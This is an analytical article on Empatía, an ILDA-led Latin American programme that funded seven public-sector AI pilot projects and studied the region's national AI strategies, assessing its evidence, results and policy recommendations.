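# Empatía: a Latin American research programme on AI ethics and AI in government

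## How Empatía began: its organisers, funders and first call for projects (2020)

Empatía is a research programme on artificial intelligence (AI) in Latin American government. Its name is Spanish for "empathy" and ends in IA, the Spanish abbreviation for AI. The Latin American Open Data Initiative (ILDA in Spanish), a non-profit legally based in Uruguay, leads the programme, with technical support from Centro Latam Digital in Mexico. The money came from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries, and the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB). Since about 2020 the organisers have supported seven AI projects for the public good and published a report on the region's national AI strategies. By 2025 they had moved on to a second phase, EmpatIA 2, which helps civil-society groups press for a say in how governments regulate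 AI.

Nearly everything on record about the programme's first year comes from people who ran or funded it. *Co-production for Artificial Intelligence project implementation*, by Cervantes and Scrollini of ILDA and Bonina of the University of Surrey, is the fullest account. Two of the three had worked on Empatía since its conception, so the paper could draw on the project proposals, the financial reports and interviews with all seven teams. Because they were writing about their own programme, the paper is more reliable on what the organisers did than on how well the programme went.

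### ILDA and its partners

ILDA started in 2012 as a research project on open data, with IDRC and Fundación Avina as collaborators. Open data is data published for anyone to use and share, such as a list of government contracts that a journalist can download, search and republish. The first researchers looked at fields including education, public budgets, public procurement and civic technology, according to *ILDA (La Iniciativa Latinoamericana por los Datos Abiertos)*, a short profile by the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data. In 2018 the project became a civil association under Uruguayan law, with help from IDRC, Avina and the Luminate Group.

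IDRC also supported ILDA through OD4D, an open-data network it funded with Global Affairs Canada and the Hewlett Foundation. ILDA was one of the network's six regional hubs. By the time Empatía began, IDRC and ILDA had worked together for most of a decade.

ILDA was already moving from open data towards AI in *Estrategia 2019*, its plan for 2019 to 2021. *Estrategia 2019* lists the ethics of new techniques for using data among four concerns for the region's digital future. ILDA wanted governments to modernise but warned against hasty adoption, and it promised decision-makers evidence on what these techniques were worth to the public. It argued that an open-data organisation should take this on because the techniques depend heavily on what data exist and how people share them. For the same reason, it wanted public data to stay open, and it called for secure systems and clear rules where organisations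 need to exchange data among themselves.

In its early years, ILDA picked research teams through calls for proposals and helped to build prototypes. Empatía's 2020 call followed much the same pattern, but focused on AI.

Centro Latam Digital's role is less well documented. Cervantes and colleagues describe it as technical support, without giving details. The centre did write a study of AI strategies, part of which went into the programme's policy report, *En busca de rumbo* (Scrollini, Cervantes and Mariscal, 2021).

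In that report the two organisations also thank the teams of Red GEALC (the region's network of digital-government officials), the Organization of American States and public servants in the Uruguayan government, but do not say what any of them did. According to its strategy, ILDA had worked with Red GEALC before, so the network may have been a route to officials in other countries, though this is a guess. Uruguay's water authority, Dinagua, ran one of the seven projects, and its digital-government agency, AGESIC, reported the progress figure that Scrollini and colleagues quote for the country's AI strategy. It is unclear whether the thanks were for either of these. In the same passage, the two organisations thank IDRC for its support but do not mention the IDB, possibly because the bank's money went to other parts of Empatía.

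### The funders and the missing grant figures

Before Empatía, IDRC had already set out a research agenda for ethical and inclusive AI in the Global South, in a 2018 white paper on AI and human development, according to a history by AI4D, an AI programme that IDRC co-funds. IDRC also argued that AI could do harm in countries with weaker institutions and legal protections, and that it could either ease or worsen gender and income inequalities.

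The IDB also had an AI ethics initiative, *fAIr LAC*, under which it planned to run experiments and pilot AI systems with governments, companies, civil society and universities, and to develop models for evaluating the ethics of such systems. Empatía had similar aims, and it is unclear how the bank divided the work between the two. Scrollini and colleagues later named fAIr LAC and the forums of the Organization of American States (OAS) as places where countries in the region exchanged ideas, but complained that the various groups working on AI seemed uncoordinated. Empatía's organisers were presumably speaking from experience, since the programme had ties to both the IDB and the OAS.

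No funding figures or grant dates for Empatía have come to light from either funder. IDRC's description of the programme lists IDRC and the IDB as supporters but gives no sums. Cervantes and colleagues had the projects' financial reports but also give no figures. The amounts may still be on record. IDRC publishes its projects' titles, dates and participating organisations in a common format for aid data, according to its *International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI)*, and ILDA's strategy includes budgets and contracts among the things the organisation would make transparent.

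A separate IDRC grant to ILDA from these years is easy to mistake for Empatía's. Pandemic PACT's *Opening data for inclusive practices in migration, public contracting* lists it at about US$528,000 for 2021 to 2023. ILDA shared the grant with the Fund for the City of New York for work on open data about migration, public contracting and gender-based violence.

Without a budget figure, we can't judge whether seven pilot projects, some training and a set of reports were a lot or a little for the money. For comparison, according to AI4D, IDRC and the Swedish aid agency SIDA jointly invested 20 million Canadian dollars in an African AI programme launched in 2020.

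### What the organisers meant by AI

Cervantes and colleagues begin by listing several meanings of AI, from systems that think or act like humans to the study of how to make computers do things that people currently do better. They use the term more narrowly, to mean mostly machine-learning tools that can analyse, cluster, automate and eventually predict, and cite Smith and Neupane's 2018 work on AI and human development for this usage. They also use "machine learning", "algorithm" and "AI" interchangeably.

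In machine learning, a programmer supplies many examples and the software adjusts itself until its outputs fit them, so the programmer does not have to write out the rule for reaching an answer. In one of the seven projects, a Chilean team used past records of factory emissions, air-quality readings and weather to build models that predict air pollution levels. Other tools classify items into categories that people have already defined, such as marking which parts of a court ruling are names. Clustering tools group similar items without predefined categories.

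Treating the three terms as one obscures the difference between algorithms that learn from data and those that don't. An algorithm is any fixed procedure for getting from an input to an output, and many involve no learning. The projects used both kinds. For instance, a Paraguayan team's main product was a Twitter bot that published procurement data, and it relied on both a trained model and an ordinary routine for extracting and loading records. A count of Empatía's "AI projects" therefore includes some fairly conventional software.

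The definition explains why an open-data organisation thought it had something to offer. A model built from examples is limited by the quality of those examples, and for public problems most of them are in government records. Scrollini and colleagues use the term data infrastructure for the technical means, services and facilities through which people produce, maintain and distribute data, including trained staff, internet access and even electricity. All seven Empatía projects depended on the state's data infrastructure, including those led by companies or civil-society groups.

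### Three aims and a theory of change

The organisers wanted to help create what Cervantes and colleagues call an "inclusive, ethically-grounded and rights-based AI field in Latin America". Under that heading they had three aims:

- a better understanding of how the public sector should develop AI policies for development, with attention to ethical, political, social and economic questions;
- more capacity among decision-makers to design and apply AI;
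- support for projects that try out AI on public problems.

Cervantes and colleagues distinguish two tasks that AI sets governments: regulating algorithms and governing with them. The programme's first aim touches on both tasks, while its third concerns governing with AI, since it involved the organisers in helping public bodies use the technology. The organisers hoped the projects they supported would produce solutions that others could copy and scale up across the region. The Paris Peace Forum, an annual gathering on international cooperation, gives a rough tally for the first two aims in its online profile of the programme, *EmpatIA* (2022). It lists training on AI principles for more than 50 decision-makers and eight reports on the state of AI policies. The tally doesn't show what the officials learned or did afterwards.

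A theory of change is a planner's account of how a programme's activities should lead to its intended result. Empatía's started from the premise that Latin American countries would struggle to make good use of AI without proper policies and design practices. The organisers thought that meeting this challenge required stronger open-data initiatives, so that data would be available and accessible, and governments that were more aware of what AI could do for development.

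Both parts are plausible, and the first follows directly from how machine learning works. But open data can still be of poor quality, with missing years or three spellings of the same town. And an official who understands what a prediction tool could do may still lack the budget for it or the staff to run and maintain it.

In its strategy for 2019 to 2021, ILDA asked whether the knowledge gained from a prototype had improved anything in the region, and suggested measuring this by the number of users and changes in policy. Those measures would set a much higher standard for Empatía than a count of trainees.

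### The 2020 call

The call for proposals opened in the summer of 2020, presumably the northern summer, since many applicants wrote about the pandemic. A panel of experts reviewed the 74 proposals received. Companies submitted 41% of them, civil-society organisations 39%, academic institutions 11% and governments 10% (the total exceeds 100%, apparently because of rounding).

That mix of applicants fits Cervantes and colleagues' view of the call as co-production, in which public bodies and outside groups jointly plan, design, deliver or assess a public service. A company or charity could apply with a tool or an idea and work with a government agency that had the problem and the data. Governments sent in the fewest proposals, although the programme was meant to improve their use of AI.

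Thirty-five proposals concerned the management of the Covid-19 emergency and 26 concerned democratic institutions and government transparency. Another six concerned climate change, four natural resources, three gender and three other issues. These figures add up to 77, although there were only 74 proposals, and Cervantes and colleagues do not explain the difference. Some proposals may have been counted under two themes, or the three under other issues may be an error, since the first five themes add up to exactly 74. Either way, the two largest themes made up about four-fifths of the proposals.

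The jury chose seven projects, or about one proposal in eleven. Cervantes and colleagues name neither the jurors nor the criteria, which might have helped explain why the selection looks quite different from the pool of proposals. By their account, none of the seven projects was about Covid-19. Three dealt with air pollution or water, though climate change and natural resources together had drawn only ten proposals. Another three aimed to make court rulings, public contracts or official gazettes easier to publish and use, and the last was about the early detection of chronic disease. Public bodies were also overrepresented. They had submitted a tenth of the applications, but in three of the seven projects the people in charge also maintained the government data. The jury may have preferred long-term problems to the pandemic, or the Covid-19 proposals may have been weaker.

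The seven projects came from six countries: two from Argentina and one each from Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Paraguay and Uruguay. (The Paris Peace Forum profile gives the number of countries as five but doesn't name them.) According to Scrollini and colleagues, most of the teams that worked across sectors already knew their partners when they applied, so the call mainly strengthened existing relationships.

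The teams were also at very different stages. Some were starting from nothing and had to use whatever government data they could get, with no clear idea of its quality. Others had finished a first stage and needed money to grow. Scrollini and colleagues acknowledge that these differences affected how well the projects did, and that the organisers had not considered them at the outset.

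## The seven projects and what they taught (2020–2022)

In their 2022 paper, Cervantes and colleagues describe all seven projects briefly and give no accuracy figures for any of the tools. Later records add some information on two of the projects: an air-pollution model in Chile and software that removes personal details from court rulings in Buenos Aires.

### Predicting air pollution in Chile

Concón, Quintero and Puchuncaví are neighbouring districts on the Chilean coast with several large industrial plants. Chile's environmental regulator, the Superintendencia del Medio Ambiente (SMA), wanted to predict air quality there, especially "critical episodes", when pollution is bad enough to call for special measures. It worked with GobLab UAI, a public innovation lab at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. The lab is part of the university's School of Government and tries to change the public sector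 through data science, according to the note on its director in Hermosilla's *A Project to Address Childhood Malnutrition Through the Use of Data*.

The team used three kinds of data. Emissions records from the factories show how much pollution goes into the air. Weather records help explain where it ends up, since the same smoke can blow out to sea one day and over a town the next. Readings from monitoring stations show how dirty the air was at particular places. The models learned to predict these readings.

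The team used these data to build regression models, which predict a number, such as the concentration of a pollutant, and classification models, which predict a category, in this case whether a critical episode will occur. Suppose a power station is emitting more than usual one morning and the wind is blowing towards a town. A regression model might estimate that a pollutant will reach 180 micrograms per cubic metre at the town's monitoring station. A classification model might put the chance of a critical episode at 70%, and the regulator would have to decide whether that was high enough to act on. The team also added new data sources and explored a deep-learning model, which passes the data through many layers of calculation and can pick up more complicated patterns.

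The area suits this approach because a few plants produce nearly all the pollution. According to the Ministerio del Medio Ambiente's *Presentacion avances 2024* (2024), AES Andes accounted for 68% of emissions under the area's clean-up plan from 2018 to 2023, ENAP Concón for 19% and the Quintero power station for 7%. Good records from these three sites would therefore provide most of the emissions data the model needs. However, if one of the plants closed or changed its fuel, the patterns in the old data would no longer hold and someone would have to retrain the model.

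The models' performance is unknown. An accuracy figure alone wouldn't be enough to judge them, because critical episodes are presumably uncommon. If there were ten in a year, a model that predicted "no episode" every day would be right 97% of the time but useless. The regulator would need to know how many episodes the model predicted correctly, how many of its alarms were false, and how many hours' warning it gave.

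Cervantes and colleagues report that the project helped SMA fulfil its legal mandate and made the information easier for the public to access. They don't mention SMA ever acting on a forecast.

SMA still has a use for such a model. In May 2025 it ordered a programme of inspections for managing critical episodes in the same three districts, according to its resolution *Instruye programa de fiscalización año 2025* (2025). In March 2026 its staff were still evaluating data from the local monitoring networks (Leiva Campos, *Evaluación de información redes de calidad del aire Puchuncaví, Quintero y Concón*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Empatía models play any part in this work.

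### Dust from satellites, water intakes from the air

Argentina's space agency, CONAE, also worked on air pollution, but on a national scale. Its project was about PM10, inhalable airborne particles up to ten micrometres across. A satellite can cover places without monitoring stations, but it measures particles through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so a model has to estimate how many are near the ground.

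CONAE's partners were the Mario Gulich Institute for Advanced Space Studies, the environment ministry and researchers from CONICET, the national research council. They set out to automate the whole process, from downloading and preparing the satellite data to estimating PM10 and publishing daily and monthly maps in formats that other software can read. Cervantes and colleagues do not report comparing the maps with readings from ground stations kept out of the training data, which would be the obvious check.

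In Uruguay, the water authority, Dinagua, wanted better control over who takes water from the country's rivers and other water bodies. It hired consultants to build a computer-vision tool that learns to recognise water intakes in aerial images. An official could then compare the intakes on the map with the permits on file, which would be much quicker than travelling along the rivers. Brazil's national water agency was a partner, but its role is unclear. It is also unclear how many intakes the tool found or missed.

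### Anonymising court rulings in Buenos Aires

Before publishing its rulings, a court has to remove the names, addresses and other details that could identify the people in them. Criminal Court No. 10 in Buenos Aires has had an open-data policy since 2016, according to KTH, a Swedish technical university. For Empatía, the court worked with Cambá, a technology cooperative, on a tool for this task called IA². The court provided documents and legal knowledge, while Cambá trained the model and built the interface and infrastructure.

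IA² looks for likely personal data in Spanish-language rulings. It also extracts details of gender-violence cases and arranges them in a table for the court's open database, according to an entry on the project from fAIr LAC, the IDB's AI ethics initiative. The court first used AI models in 2019, according to the same entry, so Empatía was probably paying to improve a tool that already existed in some form.

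By June 2021 the court was reporting that it had "significantly improved document anonymization times". The entry gives no figures and lists cultural issues and a lack of funding as the main obstacles. UNESCO's 2023 AI toolkit for judges also covered IA². IRCAI's *IA² tool by Cambá Cooperative*, which draws on the toolkit, repeats that IA² saves time, also without figures. Cervantes and colleagues name the judiciaries of Costa Rica and of Nuevo León in Mexico as indirect beneficiaries but do not say whether either installed IA².

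A court would want to know how accurate the software is as well as how fast. If a ruling mentions people by name 40 times and the software catches 95% of the mentions, it misses two, and one is enough to expose a victim. Someone therefore has to check every document, and the time this takes should be subtracted from the time saved.

The same court later helped to develop a second anonymiser, AymurAI, with the group DataGénero. Like IA², it removes personal details and collects data on gender violence. An undated version of AymurAI's code page describes it as a prototype in use only at Court No. 10. In September 2025 the court's judge, Pablo Casas, presented it to the AI committee of the Consejo de la Magistratura de la Ciudad Autónoma de Buenos Aires, which administers the city's courts. According to the council's minutes, *Acta de la reunión del 24 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), Casas said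 that the tool was free and open source, ran without an internet connection, and required a person to check its output. It was already in use in the courts of three Argentine provinces and in Chile.

The council has since adopted AymurAI. Its *Manual de uso AymurAI* (2026, updated in August) dates the official approval to that same September meeting, although the minutes record only the presentation. Court staff load a ruling, correct the software's labels, and download the anonymised version.

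AymurAI may not be a successor to the earlier tool, IA². Neither the minutes nor the manual mentions IA², and it is unclear whether the developers reused any of its code. The court's interest in open data began about four years before Empatía, so although the programme may have helped, the court would quite possibly have got an anonymiser without it. Court No. 13, in the same city, also used AI to anonymise its own cases, though not necessarily IA². Fabrizzi and Mitelli explain how in *El uso de inteligencia artificial para la anonimización de datos sensibles*.

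### Contracts, gazettes and health risks

The other three projects relied mainly on data that governments had already published. In Paraguay, the Centro de Desarrollo Sostenible (CDS) ran Control Cívico, a set of Twitter bots that posted information about public contracts in Paraguay and Colombia. A server automatically updated the data, which came from the two countries' procurement agencies. CDS had spent years helping both agencies publish in the Open Contracting Data Standard, a common format for information on government contracts. With a shared format, a developer doesn't have to start over for each country.

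CDS hoped the bots would get more citizens to monitor public spending. Posting the data makes that easier, but someone still has to read the posts, notice a suspicious contract and act on it. Cervantes and colleagues list journalists and technically minded users among the beneficiaries, but give no example of anyone who used the posts to find and act on a suspicious contract.

Brazil's Querido Diário ("Dear Diary", a pun on the Portuguese word for an official gazette) worked with municipal gazettes. Municipalities publish these separately, so a citizen who wants to compare several towns has to search several places. The Open Knowledge Foundation and its volunteers wrote software to collect the gazettes, classify their contents and publish them in one place in more accessible formats. Its partners included an institute of mathematics and statistics and the cloud-hosting company DigitalOcean.

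The project began with little contact with public institutions, but the foundation reports that some municipalities later asked to use its tools on their own gazettes. This is one of the programme's more encouraging results because those municipalities apparently came forward by themselves, although the foundation doesn't seem to have said how many did. The official list of 2,226 municipalities as direct beneficiaries is less convincing, since it comes with no explanation of how the team arrived at the number or what each municipality gained.

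In Mexico, ProsperIA built online calculators that estimate a person's risk of diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. It started with public data, mainly from the national health and nutrition survey. With Empatía's support, it adjusted its risk models, tested them on subgroups and put adaptive questionnaires online, in which each question depends on the previous answers. Testing on subgroups matters because a model can be accurate on average and still underestimate the risk for a group such as older women in rural areas. The paper doesn't report the results of these tests. This gap is more serious here than it would be for a Twitter bot, because someone with a falsely low score might put off seeing a doctor.

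ProsperIA had enough expertise to build the calculators alone. It looked for partners afterwards, including the Mexican Diabetes Federation, because it needed organisations that saw patients every day and could recommend the service. It listed 220 million indirect beneficiaries, meaning everyone in Latin America and the Caribbean at risk of severe complications from chronic disease. That figure measures the size of the problem. The number of people who filled in a questionnaire would have been far more useful, and ProsperIA presumably had it, since it was monitoring how people used the calculators.

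### Who worked with whom

Cervantes and colleagues compared these different projects using a grid that Nabatchi, Sancino and Sicilia published in 2017. Its columns are four phases of a public service. In co-commissioning, public bodies and outsiders decide together which services to provide and for whom. In co-design, they plan the service, drawing on the experience of its users. In co-delivery, they provide or improve it together, and in co-assessment, they monitor and evaluate it.

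The rows are three levels of co-production: individual, group and collective. Cervantes and colleagues don't define these, but they seem to use "individual" for projects that one organisation ran largely by itself, "group" for close work between teams, and "collective" for work with a wide range of participants or beneficiaries. They placed the seven projects as follows:

| Level | Co-commissioning | Co-design | Co-delivery | Co-assessment |
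|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Dinagua | – | ProsperIA | Control Cívico |
| Group | CONAE | GobLab UAI and SMA | IA² | – |
| Collective | – | – | Querido Diário | – |

In their introduction, Cervantes and colleagues write that most of the cases succeeded in co-delivery. Only three of the seven are in that column, so co-delivery is the most common phase but does not account for a majority. They also conclude that co-production of AI can happen at any level and in any phase. Each row and each column has at least one project, though five of the twelve combinations are empty.

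Some of the placements are debatable. CONAE is listed under co-commissioning, but its cell describes researchers designing algorithms together, which sounds like co-design. Dinagua ran its project alone, and according to the paper, the work became co-production only when the agency hired a consultant. By that standard, almost any government that pays an IT contractor is co-producing, which makes the term too broad to be very informative.

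Ordinary citizens also rarely appear in the grid. The paper's opening question is about the role of citizens and the private sector in public AI projects, but nearly all the partners were organisations: a university lab, a cooperative, hospitals and government agencies. The main exception is Querido Diário, which has volunteers.

### Data, champions and short-term money

The organisers drew their lessons mainly from what the teams told them in interviews, progress reports and community calls. These accounts are good evidence of where projects got stuck, but weaker evidence of whether the tools worked. The organisers were judging their own programme, the teams were reporting to the programme that supported them, and the interviews didn't include the patients, journalists or court users who were supposed to benefit. There was also no comparison group. The 67 unsuccessful applicants might have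 provided a rough one if someone had asked how many of them went ahead without Empatía's help.

Data quality caused the most trouble. All seven projects relied on government data, and Scrollini and colleagues warn that projects are likely to fail where the state's data infrastructure is poor. At CONAE, Dinagua and SMA the project leaders maintained the data themselves. This gave them more control but required money, trained staff and, often, someone who remembered what previous governments had done. Cervantes and colleagues say that how well these three projects succeeded depended on whether they could get high-quality, standardised data, but they don't say which did best.

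Teams that already knew their data moved faster. The main examples are Control Cívico and ProsperIA, which could both reuse data that public bodies had published to a consistent standard for years. Knowing the data seems to have helped, but some projects were already in a second phase when they joined the programme, so part of the advantage may have come from starting earlier.

Cervantes and colleagues describe these two projects as having the least interaction with the state, which suggests that good published data can sometimes help a team more than a close partnership can. This complicates the case for co-production. Yet they also report that CDS worked very closely with Paraguay's procurement agency. CDS probably needed less help during the project because it had already collaborated with the agency to standardise its data.

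Scrollini and colleagues also report administrative difficulties, including delays in signing contracts, higher costs than expected and some late deliveries. They found that projects involving the public sector did better with a "champion", a person who kept up the links between the partners, sometimes without being involved in the daily work. But champions usually have other jobs, and a project that depends on one person slows down when that person is busy. Court No. 10 may be an example of this dependence. Casas presented AymurAI in September 2025 and returned in December with another tool, an AI agent that works on a database of all the court's rulings, according to the Consejo de la Magistratura de la Ciudad Autónoma de Buenos Aires' *Acta de la reunion del 10 de diciembre de 2025* (2025). Such energy gets tools built, but it is hard to know what would happen to them under a different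 judge.

Several institutions hired consultants because they had no AI specialists on staff. The public sector struggles to match technology companies' salaries, so working with outsiders may be the only realistic way for a small agency to try the technology. But Cervantes and colleagues see it as a short-term solution. When the consultant leaves, the agency may have a working tool and nobody who can repair it. Paying an outside firm to maintain the tool requires steady funding, which in practice often means another grant from an international organisation.

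Empatía itself provided such grants, so the organisers were describing a weakness in their own model. The problem remains. At the September 2025 meeting in Buenos Aires, Juan Corvalán, representing the public prosecutor's office, argued that it matters more whether a system is sustainable and can gain new functions over time than whether it is free. Another public office had made no progress in automating its procedures because it lacked the budget.

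### Changes inside the agencies

Cervantes and colleagues argue that the projects also changed how some of the public bodies worked. GobLab's policy was to document everything on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. SMA had no such policy and did not usually publish its code or documentation. Leaders on both sides said that the collaboration had improved their processes and shown SMA the value of working openly. Their comments do not establish that SMA now publishes its code, and no public copy of the air-pollution models has turned up.

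Dinagua made a more concrete change, rewriting its data-collection guidelines after the project to standardise details such as the colour and size of the water intakes. The paper's wording probably refers to how staff mark the intakes on the images. A computer-vision model learns from examples that people have marked by hand, so if two employees mark the same kind of intake differently, the model is trained on contradictory examples. Consistent marking should make the next round of training easier, and it would give Dinagua better records of its water intakes even if the agency never used the tool again.

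## The 2021 study of national AI strategies and its recommendations

Besides supporting the seven projects, Empatía's organisers studied what governments in the region planned to do about AI. Scrollini and colleagues published the results in November 2021 in *En busca de rumbo* ("In search of direction"), a short report meant to help governments design their strategies. They found that the region had no common direction and that some countries were far ahead of others.

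The report's summary lists eight countries: Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Uruguay. The programme probably produced a separate study on each, since the Paris Peace Forum profile mentions eight reports on AI policy. The regional overview adds Costa Rica, Paraguay and Peru, for a total of eleven.

### Two ways of sorting AI policies

Governments in the region had no agreed definition of a national AI strategy. Some said they had a strategy when they had only a road map with broad goals. Others had several AI initiatives with similar aims but nothing to coordinate them.

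To compare such different efforts, Scrollini and colleagues borrowed two classifications. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, sorts individual policies into four groups:

- governance, such as national strategies;
- funding, such as research money and postgraduate scholarships;
- enablers and incentives, such as research infrastructure and networks for collaboration;
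- regulation and guidance, including bodies that supervise the ethics of AI.

CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, sorts whole strategies into three types. The first type concentrates on research and development. The other two involve the whole of government, one with specific policies for each sector and the other without them.

The OECD's scheme classifies individual AI policies, while CIFAR's classifies national strategies. A country with an ethics committee and a scholarship programme but no plan connecting them would therefore have two AI policies under the OECD's scheme but no strategy to classify under CIFAR's.

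Scrollini and colleagues write that combining the schemes allowed them to assess the region's efforts, but they don't assign any country to a category in their country entries. Doing so would have been useful. Chile's policy concentrates on research, development and innovation, so it seems to fit CIFAR's first type. Brazil's deals separately with the public sector, industry and public security, which is closer to a strategy with sector policies. Uruguay's covers only the government's own use of AI and doesn't fit any of the three types very well.

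### Eleven countries in 2021

Six of the eleven countries had a strategy or something equivalent. Brazil published its strategy in April 2021, after a working group involved more than 700 people from government, business, universities and civil society. Colombia's 2019 policy also covers robotics, quantum computing and other new technologies. It is the only one for which Scrollini and colleagues give a cost, about 121.6 billion pesos (over US$30 million at the time).

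Chile's policy was new when Empatía's report came out. The president had asked the science ministry for it in August 2019, and the ministry published it in late October 2021, with about 70 priority actions and 180 initiatives to run until 2030. The decree approving it appeared in the official gazette on 3 December, after the report, according to the Diario Oficial de la República de Chile's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021).

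Scrollini and colleagues date Uruguay's strategy to 2019, although the public consultation draft, AGESIC's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial para el Gobierno Digital*, is from 2020. AGESIC reported that the strategy was 70% complete, but it is unclear whether this refers to tasks started, tasks finished or something else. The entry on Peru has even less information about results and mainly describes the secretariat in charge.

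Several government bodies drew up Argentina's 2019 plan with outside participation. The next government downgraded it to a "reference document", and Scrollini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone was carrying it out.

Mexico's government launched the region's first AI strategy in March 2018, after an assessment that drew on more than 80 experts, according to *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2022), a report by the OECD and CAF, a Latin American development bank. One of the strategy's five actions was to keep the work going through changes of administration. A new president took office that December, and officials who had worked on the strategy reported that much of the country's digital-government work then stopped. A coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups carried on and published its own AI agenda in 2020,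 but the OECD and CAF could not get the government to clarify whether the strategy or the agenda was official policy. Scrollini and colleagues were less cautious and wrote that Mexico no longer had a strategy for AI in the public sector.

The other four countries had never had a national AI strategy. Ecuador and Paraguay had digital agendas, and Ecuador's included an objective on AI. Bolivia had made what Scrollini and colleagues call great advances, but these were scattered across decrees, laws and other documents. OECD and CAF, however, put Bolivia in their lowest group for capacity to use AI in government. The two reports also differ on Costa Rica. Scrollini and colleagues say it was making no effort towards a strategy, while OECD and CAF say it was working on a road map for one with the IDB.

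### Why the counts disagree

Scrollini and colleagues say that an IDB report credited twelve countries with AI strategies. In their own overview a few pages later, they find no strategy in force in four of them: Costa Rica, Ecuador, Mexico and Paraguay, but they don't comment on the contradiction.

They may have misread the IDB report, *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Gómez Mont, Del Pozo and colleagues, 2020). Its subtitle lists "12 Country Snapshots", but a country can have a snapshot without having a strategy. OECD and CAF cite the same report only as evidence that Ecuador had held discussions about developing AI. But Scrollini presumably knew the bank's work fairly well, since the IDB thanks both Scrollini and Gómez Mont for serving on fAIr LAC's advisory group.

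Other counts from about the same time also differ. The table compares Empatía's findings with those of the OECD and CAF and with *Public Policy*, an undated online map by the regional digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales.

| Country | Scrollini and colleagues | OECD and CAF | Derechos Digitales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Plan, no sign of execution | Strategy | Strategy |
| Brazil | Strategy | Strategy | In development |
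| Chile | Strategy | Strategy | In development |
| Colombia | Strategy | Strategy | Strategy |
| Mexico | Abandoned | Status unclear | In development |
| Peru | Strategy | Forthcoming | None |
| Uruguay | Strategy | Strategy for the public sector | Strategy |

Timing explains some of the differences. The map probably dates from before April 2021, when Brazil published its strategy, and Peru may have released a document that it had not yet formally adopted. But timing doesn't explain the differences over Argentina and Mexico, which depend on whether a strategy is a document or something a government is actually doing. Academic researchers had the same problem. *Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez, 2021) includes Mexico among the six countries whose strategies it analyses.

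This matters to anyone using the counts. A funder who believed that twelve countries had strategies might pay to help carry them out, when several of those countries still needed to decide what they wanted. Scrollini and colleagues therefore recommend that the region agree on what a strategy is, what it should contain and how to measure progress. This is one of their more useful suggestions and would be fairly inexpensive.

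### Advice on national strategies

The recommendations come in three groups. In the first, Scrollini and colleagues recommend that each country have a consistent strategy suited to its own circumstances. Their list of what it should contain includes general principles, rules for using AI in areas such as health and education, and legal norms that make someone responsible when AI is used. It also includes a leading university centre to train and attract specialists, research on AI's social effects, support for smaller companies, fair access to data, public education and policies to include vulnerable groups.

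Few people would object to these recommendations, but they aren't ranked, and a small country can't carry them all out at once. They also include few costs, deadlines or responsible bodies. OECD and CAF found similar gaps in the region's existing strategies, most of which had measurable goals but lacked time frames, funding mechanisms and ways to monitor progress. Reporting on a later index by the UN's economic commission for the region, Intelligent CIO LATAM still mentions poor impact evaluation as a reason AI policies were less effective.

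In the report's defence, a deadline that suited Brazil would make little sense for Paraguay, and outsiders can't tell a government which ministry should be in charge. But Scrollini and colleagues could have given a worked example for one country, with a budget and a timetable, and they had Colombia's cost estimate to start from.

### Buying, opening and supervising algorithms

The second group of recommendations, on implementation, is more specific. Scrollini and colleagues had seen few cases in which AI had radically changed how a public body worked, though it was helping some to analyse, classify and monitor information. They wanted governments to be able to check that the tools worked as intended. They recommended better data governance, training to help officials and civil-society groups follow the technology, and four other measures, though the report describes each in only a line or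 two.

The first measure is transparent procurement with proper technical specifications. Before buying a system, an agency would publish the problem it wanted to solve and the standard the system had to meet. A court buying software to anonymise rulings, for example, could require bidders to process 200 rulings they had never seen and set a limit on how many names they could miss. The court could also specify in the contract who owns the model and who repairs it. Many agencies would have difficulty writing such specifications because they had no AI specialists, as Empatía's own projects had shown.

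Governments should also use open algorithms, which outsiders can inspect. For a conventional program, publishing the code may be enough, since the code contains the rules. With machine learning, an auditor would also need the trained model and ideally the data used to train it. A court can't publish rulings full of victims' names, but it could let an auditor test the software on its premises. Publishing everything about a system that looks for tax fraud could also help people avoid detection.

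An algorithm register would be a public list of the automated systems that a government uses. Each entry could give the system's purpose, the agency responsible, the supplier and the data involved. A patient or benefit claimant could then find out that a system exists, which is usually necessary before anyone can challenge it. *Sistemas de IA en América Latina y el Caribe* (2025), compiled by Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, is a similar list that classifies public-sector systems by the type of task they perform and how they interact with people, among other things. However, researchers outside government can list only the systems they find. A government could order its agencies to report theirs, but it would need to define "algorithmic system" clearly, or agencies could leave out systems they didn't want to disclose. A register also wouldn't show whether the systems worked.

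The fourth and last measure is to create oversight bodies with members from government, civil society and the private sector. In principle, the officials would know how the agency works, the companies would understand the technology, and the civil-society members would speak for people affected by it. Such a body could review the register, ask for test results and investigate complaints. The report doesn't specify whether it could stop the use of a system, or whether companies that sell AI to the government could be members. Without the power to demand documents, the body would depend on agencies to share them voluntarily.

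The four measures would work best together. The oversight body could use the register to see which systems to examine, the procurement documents to learn what each system was supposed to do, and the open algorithms to check whether it does.

### Working together as a region

In the third group of recommendations, on collaboration and growth, Scrollini and colleagues call for more regional investment in shared products and companies, joint scientific research, and regular reviews of progress in regional forums. Countries have strong reasons to share when they have similar problems and the same language, as with software for anonymising Spanish-language court rulings.

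The OECD and CAF reached much the same conclusion a few months later. They found no shared AI strategy or agreement among the region's governments, although the European Union, the Nordic and Baltic states and others had made joint commitments. The first of their 13 recommendations was to explore a regional strategy for AI in the public sector. They also pointed to efforts that already worked, such as a hackathon that began in Uruguay and spread to five other countries.

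Scrollini and colleagues add that philanthropic funders and private investors have an opportunity to build up the field. That may well be true, but ILDA relied on such funders, so it was not a neutral adviser on the subject.

### A high priority or a low one

According to Scrollini and colleagues, governments could make AI a high priority so as not to miss the opportunity, or a low priority, limiting the harm without investing much. But they could not ignore it, because AI was already part of daily life.

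This is sensible advice for a poor country, and a separate list of recommendations for the low-priority option would have made it better. A government that chose that option could probably skip the university centre and the support for companies, and start with a register, procurement rules and some form of oversight.

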